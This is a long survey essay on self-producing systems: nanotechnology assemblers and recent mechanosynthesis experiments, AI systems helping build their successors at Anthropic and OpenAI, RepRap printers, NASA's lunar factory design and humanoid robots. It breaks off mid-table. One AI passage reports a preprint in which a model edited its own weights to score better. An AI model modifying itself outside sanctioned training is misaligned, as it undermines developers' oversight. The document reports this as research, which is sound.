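Fear of grey goo did much to make replication an embarrassing subject in nanotechnology. But a system can be capable of runaway replication without being autogenous, and vice versa. A virus can spread out of control even though it isn't autogenous, while a nanofactory that builds more nanofactories is autogenous but stops if nobody delivers its chemicals.

To replicate out of control, a machine would need to move, extract materials and energy from its natural surroundings, and carry its own instructions. This would require nearly complete closure in the wild, which is much harder than building copies from purified feedstock. In its 2010 conference announcement, the Foresight Institute named growth rates and feedstock closure as the technical details that decide whether grey goo is possible.

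Phoenix and Drexler thought someone could build grey goo deliberately, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to try. They wanted a ban on building anything like it, but they were more worried about new weapons. Their safety argument depends on designers leaving out abilities that a factory doesn't need, and it works just as well for a factory that can reproduce itself.

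### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and soft machines

Whether Drexler's machines are feasible is a separate question, and Smalley made two objections in 2001. He called the first the problem of fat fingers. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so neighbouring atoms, and he thought an assembler would have to control all of them at once. By his argument, there wouldn't be enough room for its manipulators, which would themselves be made of atoms. His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom that bonded to a manipulator might not come off at the right place.

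Drexler and several colleagues replied that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. When Smalley and Drexler debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but said it weakened Drexler's case, because enzymes need water and water-based chemistry can't produce things like crystalline silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right positions without a solvent, using neither fingers nor enzymes. Smalley did not believe that simple mechanical motion could make two molecules react only in the desired way. This form of the disagreement was the most useful because an experiment could test it.

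The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote the Physics World article on the future of nanotechnology, had a different objection. He thought radical nanotechnology was possible, since cells are full of molecular machines, but doubted that tiny gears and bearings were the best way to get there, because physics is different at that scale. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005), the record of a public debate in Nottingham, gave the example of a submarine a few nanometres long. Water would act like an extremely thick fluid around it, molecules would constantly knock it about, and its structure would flex. Living cells use this motion, which lets their proteins drift into contact and fold by themselves. Jones recommended soft, flexible designs that do the same.

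The usual reply is that a nanofactory would be dry inside, so its parts would not have to move through a liquid. They would still vibrate with heat, however. The typical size of the vibration is

√(*kT*/*K*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *K* is the stiffness of the part. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, which is accurate enough to choose between neighbouring atoms. An arm a hundred times more flexible wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. This is why Drexler wanted to build with materials like diamond. Richard Jones also asked how such a factory could take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules that would react with its machinery, and vibration calculations don't answer that.

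In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress. It said that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency such systems would achieve, but it did not declare them impossible. It recommended funding researchers who could link their theoretical models to experiments. This was a fair judgement at the time, when theory was far ahead of the experiments.

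### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes the work as the experimental continuation of more than two decades of theory. The three main papers are all preprints from the company, so the results still need independent confirmation.

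The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface by moving a sharp tip just above it and measuring the current that crosses the gap. Researchers have used these tips to move individual atoms for more than three decades. But they rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes chemical reactions hard to repeat.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual roles of the probe and the surface. They scattered tall molecules on a silicon surface and used a silicon probe with a flat end. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe and can also react with it, so the end of the probe becomes the building site. The molecule is a small cage with three legs that attach to the surface and a pair of carbon atoms at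 the top, capped with iodine until needed. With the cap off and the voltage at zero, the researchers brought the probe to the molecule and removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule to add carbon atoms in pairs. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the site, which left two silicon atoms ready to react. Then they brought the probe closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until one of the carbon atoms bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the probe away, the pair broke off from the molecule and settled onto the site. They placed nine pairs in an X shape, and in other experiments they added a second pair on top of the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

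In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) got much less predictable results on bare silicon. The same molecule left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom every time.

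| Operation | Source | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |
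| Remove a silicon atom with the new molecule | Blue and colleagues | 163 of 163 (100%) |

These results count against Smalley's final position. The researchers moved the probe straight in and straight out, in a vacuum and without enzymes, and usually got the reaction they wanted. Future Timeline (2026), a blog, notes that the method avoids the old problem of picking up an atom and releasing it, because the carbon pair starts out as part of the tool. But Smalley was right that releasing atoms is difficult. On bare silicon, the carbon stayed behind about half the time, and the researchers needed a prepared surface or a redesigned tool to control the outcome. They have shown this for only a few reactions. Most of the work was done at 4 kelvin, where thermal vibration is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature, although the new molecule also worked at 77 kelvin.

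Error rates are far too high for making machine parts. The four-step sequence that produces a pair of four-carbon chains succeeds only about 70% of the time. Hall's mills were supposed to make parts of about ten thousand atoms, which would take 5,000 steps at two atoms per step. An even chance of a perfect part would require no more than about one failure in 7,200 steps. The best result for placing carbon so far is two failures in 73. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by removing stray silicon atoms from the surface.

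### Has the loop begun to close?

The apparatus in Ottawa is productive, but it is a large laboratory instrument and makes none of its own parts. Technicians produce the silicon probes by lithography and etching, and chemists synthesize the tool molecules. Each carbon pair uses up one tool molecule, which contains several dozen atoms and is therefore larger than the 18-carbon X. The patterns it builds are still on the lowest rung of Hall's ladder because they have a shape but no moving parts.

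A US Department of Energy project to sharpen the tips of scanning microscopes atom by atom comes closest to a tool making part of itself. The microscope would use a molecular tool to pull unwanted atoms off its own tip, checking the result as it went. This would only improve an existing part, and the project's description presents it as an aim rather than a result.

DNA researchers have come closer to replication. In 2017 a group at New York University reported pairs of DNA tiles that served as templates for more pairs, so their number doubled with each cycle of heating and ultraviolet light. But the researchers supplied the tiles ready-made, so the system has the same limitation as von Neumann's crystal. Outside biology, no nanoscale device is known to have made its own parts and assembled them into another working device.

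Hall's deadline for closing the loop in nanotechnology falls between 2028 and 2030. In 2010 he placed the field in the experimental phase of his scheme, and the new results still belong there. They are progress towards the molecular machine tools he expected at technical takeoff, but his forecast will almost certainly fail. To match the four million atoms of Drexler's robot arm, the largest carbon pattern would have to double about 18 times, or roughly once every three months until the end of 2030. The arm also needs joints that move, and nobody has yet built a moving part by placing its atoms this way.

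## Artificial intelligence under the test

Nanotechnology has not yet produced a device that helps build the next one. AI looks much closer to autogeny, since Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, the AI company that develops it. How close AI is depends on what it has to produce, because people use "self-improvement" to mean at least three different things.

One kind of self-production is a mind building its own skills by learning. Hall had this in mind when he contrasted a human chess player with a chess program. Today's language models pass this test during training. They learn to translate French or find bugs from examples, without anyone programming those skills, and store what they learn in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model stops learning in this sense.

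Another is a program that rewrites itself. The third is a technology whose systems do the research for their successors, or AI R&D automation. Drexler separated these two in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that AI development could automate itself task by task, using many different systems, without any single program that changes its own workings. (A program that copies itself onto more computers does something else again, since the copies are no better than the original.)

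Evidence for programs that rewrite themselves is thin so far. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors on a model with 27 billion weights. The model received its own weights and some practice maths problems, tried edits to the weights, and either submitted an edit or withdrew it. It submitted three edits in eight reported sessions. The best one raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and no edited model edited itself again. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems get better at producing further improvements in limited settings, but that no study had established reliably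 accelerating self-improvement.

Hall's claim about revolutions depends mainly on the third kind, where the systems in use help people build better ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts the classic argument for it, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good assumed that each improvement would make the next one at least as easy to achieve, and most of the present dispute is about that assumption.

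### The bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether a learning machine could keep improving itself without limit. Turing had similarly proposed a machine that learns in 1950. He estimated that sixty programmers could write an intelligent program in fifty years, and suggested that they instead write a much simpler "child machine" and teach it. Hall put the cost of teaching at less than 1% of the cost of programming.

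By 2007, half a century of failed attempts had convinced many AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement was impossible. They called the belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". They most often mentioned AM and Eurisko, programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to short programs, and Eurisko could also change the rules of thumb that guided its search. Both started well but then made little further progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1983 that small changes to a short program often produced another meaningful idea because the programming language was so close to mathematics, but as the programs got longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense.

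Hall thought it ironic that critics picked on these two, since they had come closest to the kind of learning everybody wanted. Other programs either learned from experience within one narrow area or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

The sceptics had two more arguments. The first was that no known intelligence improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and human intelligence does not undergo runaway growth either. The second concerned inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some conclusions over others. A system that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn a line from two points but can never learn a curve. A strong bias therefore makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak bias makes it too slow to be useful.

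Hall used the word "universality" for the ability to improve without limit, which he distinguished from both human-level intelligence and speed. If people can build an AI as clever as themselves, that AI can presumably build another, but the series might stay at the same level forever. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks and still reach the same limit.

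Some of his arguments for universality are only suggestive. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method of prediction that finds any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out, but no known barrier prevents ever better approximations. Evolution searches through possible designs much as AM did, yet it kept producing new ones after single-celled life. And living cells already reproduce themselves, so the fact that no factory could do so in 2007 did not show that machines cannot.

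### The argument from the scientific community

Hall found it decisive that the scientific community as a whole does not share the limits of individual scientists, who have limited memories, age, and can get stuck in one way of thinking. There seems to be no upper bound on what the community can eventually learn. This also answers the objection about bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community contains people with many different biases, and sooner or later somebody has one that fits. Hall gave the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field.

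Hall reasoned that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organize them like a scientific community. He concluded from this that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but he thought it would start later than people feared. An average human mind might fall just short of universality, so self-improvement could not begin until there was a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Any takeoff would also be slower than writers such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested, because scientists take years to develop a theory and engineers take more years to apply it.

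I think "no upper bound" does not imply takeoff, because the science allows for a community that keeps learning forever at a falling rate.

Science has grown exponentially, as Hall says, but so has the number of scientists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress needed ever more research. A scientific community of fixed size would keep making discoveries, but more and more slowly. Hall's argument therefore supports unlimited learning much better than it supports an exponential takeoff.

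### Programmers before truck drivers

Hall's predictions have a mixed record. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do much of. One likely reason is that a computer can easily check code by running it, so an AI can practise on a huge scale.

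This mistake matters more than most because AI that can program can help develop better AI. If the first capable AIs had done secretarial work instead, they would have done little to speed up the development of their successors. One of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff was that automatic programming was weak, which is no longer true.

Hall also thought that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each would roughly match one person. The systems of 2026 are not human-level across the board, but they are cheap enough to run in large numbers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the average researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in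 October, eleven times as much as in May. Hall expected research-level AIs to come first and a community of them afterwards. Instead, many agents are already running together, though they cannot yet do a scientist's whole job.

His 2008 forecast that the loop would close in AI within about a decade was too early. Before February 2025, Claude still wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase.

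### What the companies report

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. That share is a poor measure of progress, since a thousand routine lines raise it more than one good idea does. Writing code is also only part of the work, and the parts that AI does not speed up limit how fast the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

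OpenAI aims to have an AI model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November, OpenAI published a report estimating how often its agents already complete research tasks without help, according to Infobae's summary.

| Measure | Company | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Anthropic | A few per cent (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
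| Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete unaided | OpenAI | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete unaided | OpenAI | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

Agents still fail to finish about two thirds of the longer tasks without help, and even those tasks would take a person a day at most. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may have come from its researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Success varies a lot with the kind of work. Agents handled 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

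The November report also covered where the ideas came from. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

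GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI defines the threshold as roughly the benefit each researcher would have gained in 2024 from having a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to having such an engineer and a 2024 model. The poll was small, and the respondents had built the model.

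Some researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before using it on a larger scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would remain better than agents at generating ideas for much longer.

### A doubling at Anthropic

None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to find out during 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, at the company's invitation. It examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and computing, staffing and survey data. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

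METR's main result was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

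On these central figures, the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Staff reported a far larger effect in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its small sample and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed.

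The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic's earlier estimates fell short of a sustained doubling, including the 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model.

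Readers also have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Salvaggio points out that the company was then about to sell shares to the public. A report of rapid progress might help such a sale, though this one also drew attention to the product's dangers.

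METR thought it plausible, in a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. But one year of acceleration at one company is a weak basis for extrapolation, and a doubled pace does not show whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

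### Returns to research effort

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for example because researchers were very productive to begin with. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Whether it does depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which further progress gets harder.

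Suppose AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all the research. Whenever they double the efficiency of their algorithms, they can do twice as much research on the same chips. The first doubling takes a year. In the hard case, each further doubling needs three times as much research as the last, while in the easy case it needs one and a half times as much.

| Doubling | Research capacity | Research needed (hard case) | Months (hard case) | Research needed (easy case) | Months (easy case) |
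|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 18 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3rd | 4 | 9 | 27 | 2.25 | 6.8 |
| 4th | 8 | 27 | 40.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

AI does all the research in both cases, but progress slows down in the hard case. In the easy case each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into 48 months, as in Zeno's Factory. Progress keeps a constant pace if each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last. Economists measure this relationship by the return to research effort, the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in effort. The return is 1 when the pace is constant, about 0.6 in the hard case and 1.7 in the easy one.

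Cunningham and colleagues show that one can estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and they collect published figures for both. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model, so if computing makes up the rest, research effort has roughly tripled each year. The result depends on which estimate of efficiency growth one accepts.

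| Estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole development process, later estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

This calculation is rough, but it shows why the question is still open, since some estimates are above one and others below. The higher estimates of returns may be too high because the calculation leaves out the AI's own labour and attributes its results to people and chips. That labour is left out because no public data exist on how much computing the companies use to run AI for research.

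A return above one would be enough only if AI did all the research, as in the example. At present people and experiments also contribute, so better AI increases research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying three things: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one. On the Epoch index, this requires each additional point of capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

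The loop gain is therefore about 0.6. An outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. A loop like this can more than double the effect of outside effort and still die away if people stop adding researchers and chips. So METR's finding of a near-doubling is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

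The 9% is based on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. They published it in September, before METR's results. They think the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Even if AI gets better at doing AI research, a shortage of chips might still slow progress. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and similar work, and only 10% for final training runs. Suppose an idea takes a week to work out and a week to test. If AI could work it out instantly but testing still took a week, research would go only twice as fast.

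The opposing view is that clever researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose the most informative ones, run them on smaller models, or write code that gets more out of each chip. Whether this works well enough depends on how easily research labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their findings were inconclusive.

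METR's assessment gives the second view some support. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Computing kept growing throughout, so nobody has observed what happens when that growth stops.

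Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Progress on the parts where AI helps most could be very fast for a while, then stall until AI also gets better at the rest, such as designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea is expensive. They add that AI might improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms but stay much the same at most of the work the economy needs, which would leave the fifth premise of Hall's argument unmet.

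### Which loop has closed

AI passes Hall's simplest test because Claude helps Anthropic build the next Claude, whereas a GPS unit does not help anyone build the next GPS unit. But this test is easy to pass, since programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers.

Hall's 1999 formal definition requires that every kind of machine in the system be built by a machine within it. AI development can be described as a system in which a coding model writes training software, which produces the next coding model. Chips count as feedstock, and Hall allows control to come from outside. The system passes if the researchers' ideas count as control, but fails if they count as parts the system should make itself. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of those ideas.

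By stricter standards, AI does not yet produce itself. Hall argued in a 2007 paper that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and no company claims to have one. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and METR found that its researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

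The loop has therefore partly closed. AI systems do a large and growing share of the work on their successors, but people supply most of the direction. On the best available estimate, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

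## Printers, robots and factories that build themselves

AI systems now do much of the work on their successors' software, but people and other machines still make the hardware that runs it. Self-production is harder for a physical system, because it has to make every motor, bearing and chip it contains.

### A lunar factory in a hundred tonnes

The most detailed plan for such a system is still the lunar factory that a NASA team designed in the summer of 1980. The team wanted to land a 100-tonne "seed" of robots and equipment on the Moon and let it grow. In *Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut these into parts, and assembly robots fit the parts together. A roof of solar cells covers the disc-shaped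 factory, which is 120 metres across and uses about 1.7 megawatts.

The seed's 100 tonnes was roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. A much smaller seed would have needed a different design, because some equipment works poorly below a certain size. For example, the smallest practical acid-leaching plant weighed about a tonne, and the factory needed two slightly larger ones.

The team also chose the one-year replication time as a trial value rather than deriving it from the machinery. They then estimated that making 100 tonnes of components a year would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery. That range includes 100 tonnes, so the design passed a rough check.

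Plain doubling would give 512 factories after ten working years, with a combined output of 51,200 tonnes a year. The team's headline figure of about a million tonnes a year assumes that all the existing machinery helps build each new unit, so that capacity multiplies by about 2.7 every year instead of 2. The team also allowed two calendar years for each working year, so even the faster schedule takes twenty calendar years.

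To estimate materials closure, Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. That amount depends mostly on how many chemical elements the machinery contains.

| Composition of the machinery | Elements | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as US industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Simpler mix, based on US consumption in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
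| The lunar factory as designed | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90% closure, and nearly all the extra digging is for the last 10%. Designing the machines around 18 elements cut the digging by a factor of 66.

Parts were a bigger problem. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, but that an early factory might do better to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth as vitamin parts, such as microchips and precision instruments. Freitas and Zachary describe how the factory would make its metal and basalt parts, but for electronics they only refer to a separate feasibility study. That gap has since become harder to fill. A single machine that prints patterns on the most advanced chips now weighs more than the whole lunar seed.

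NASA never built the factory. The team estimated that a full description of its seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which is much easier to store now and fits on a cheap memory stick.

### A printer that prints half of itself

RepRap is a desktop machine that builds plastic objects from layers of melted filament. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at Bath University, started the project in 2004. According to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), he based the idea on the exchange between flowers and insects. The machine prints parts for a copy of itself, people assemble the copy, and in return the machine prints things they want.

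The first copy of a RepRap printer was working by May 2008. The parent machine had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself in about twenty minutes. The share of itself that a RepRap makes depends on how that share is measured.

| Measure | Share that RepRap prints |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, ignoring nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| The same, with plain bearings instead of ball bearings | 57% |
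| Number of parts, including nuts, bolts and washers | 13% |
| Weight | About 20% at most |

The first three figures come from Jones and colleagues. The last is calculated from their data on the second version of the machine, which weighs 7 kilograms and contains 1.1 litres of printed plastic (about 1.4 kilograms if solid). The RepRap project's website has claimed 70%. The motors, electronics and steel rods come from outside, and a person has to assemble the machine and adjust it with callipers.

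In a post for the Foresight Institute, Hall conceded that RepRap is not fully self-replicating but still called it autogenous. He thought it had a productive loop because it made about half its own parts, and he counted motors, computers and "human tinkerers" as feedstock along with plastic.

This verdict is more generous than Hall's formal definition of 1999, which requires a builder inside the system for every kind of machine in it. RepRap only makes parts, and a person assembles them. The printer passes if that person belongs to the system, but then the system also needs a way to produce people. If people are feedstock, as Hall treats them, the system has no builder for the printer. His verdict makes sense only if autogeny comes in degrees, in which case one needs to know how autogenous the printer is.

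Jones and colleagues counted four RepRap machines at the start of 2008 and estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later, a doubling every three months. But the total includes printers that people built by other methods, such as laser cutting, and nobody knows how many had parts from another RepRap. Printing a full set of parts takes about three days at the speed they give, so printing time did not limit growth. Growth depended on how quickly people decided to build the machines, and the rest of the economy could easily supply a few thousand sets of motors.

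Few owners printed more printers. In Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), a writer who had helped build one of the first RepRaps in the United States called replication the only founding idea the project got wrong. A mass-produced printer based on RepRap cost much less than one made at home. Self-production did survive in one commercial form. The Prague company of Josef Průša, an early RepRap developer, has used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for the printers it sells. But it buys the motors and electronics, and its staff assemble the printers.

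### Machines that assemble copies

Several laboratory machines have the opposite ability. They can put a copy together, but only from parts that somebody else has made.

| Replicator | What it did | What it received ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel and Roger Penrose's blocks, 1950s | Hooked together in the same pattern as a starting set | Shaped wooden blocks and a shaking surface |
| Moses, 2002 | Built a copy of a robot arm, with some human help because the structure bent | Snap-together parts of 16 kinds |
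| Suthakorn and colleagues, 2003 | Assembled a copy of a robot in 135 seconds | Finished sections of the robot and three assembly stations |
| Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | Stacked cubes into a copy of the original stack | Powered cubes that could swivel and grip each other with magnets |

Suthakorn's robot copied itself about two thousand times faster than RepRap can print its own parts, mostly because assembling finished sections is much easier than making parts. Freitas and Merkle count machines like Suthakorn's as genuine replicators, and cite them against writers who claimed that no machine could assemble a copy of itself even to the slightest degree. These machines are not autogenous, because they make none of their own parts.

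A machine shop with a robot in it could in principle do both jobs. Jones and colleagues knew of no artificial machine that had copied itself from raw materials without help, and said the existing concepts were extremely vague about the engineering.

### Robots building robots

Hall thought robots could provide the missing labour, especially in factories that make humanoid robots. Robots were building other robots long before he wrote. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where industrial robots would make more robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. Fanuc expected the plant to produce $70 million worth of goods in its first year. Within five years, it expected to produce $300 million worth with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the usual number.

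Fanuc used its own robots to make robots for decades, but this did not lead to runaway growth. Some people had expected a feedback loop in which robots would make robots cheaper, buyers would find more uses for them, and the extra sales would pay for further automation. One reason this didn't happen is that industrial robots are usually bolted to the floor and repeat a few movements. They can't fetch a missing cable, repair a jammed conveyor or build the next factory.

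Humanoid robots are supposed to be able to do such jobs because they can use tools and spaces designed for people. In early 2025, two American companies announced plans to use them to make more humanoids. Apptronik agreed with the manufacturer Jabil that new robots would try out tasks such as sorting parts and delivering them to the production line. Figure announced a factory with a planned capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year and said its robots would help with assembly. Neither announcement included a demonstration of a humanoid building another.

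Figure demonstrated a much narrower ability that year. Its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly one every 50 seconds. This work is useful, but it is one step in making a car, and people or conventional machines did the other steps.

The steps that people still do matter more as production grows. Suppose building a humanoid robot takes 100 hours of human work and the number of workers stays the same. Each time output doubles, the human work per robot has to halve. After ten doublings, people can spend less than six minutes on each robot, including time spent repairing the factory and looking for faults. A company that automates 90% of the work can increase output tenfold, or a little over three doublings, before it needs more people.

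Humanoid robots also depend on parts from elsewhere. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets, which the robots' motors use, had affected production of Tesla's humanoid. Extra labour in Tesla's factory could not have replaced the magnets.

### How fast robots could double

The research organization Forethought has tried to estimate what would happen if robots took over all this work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

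| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
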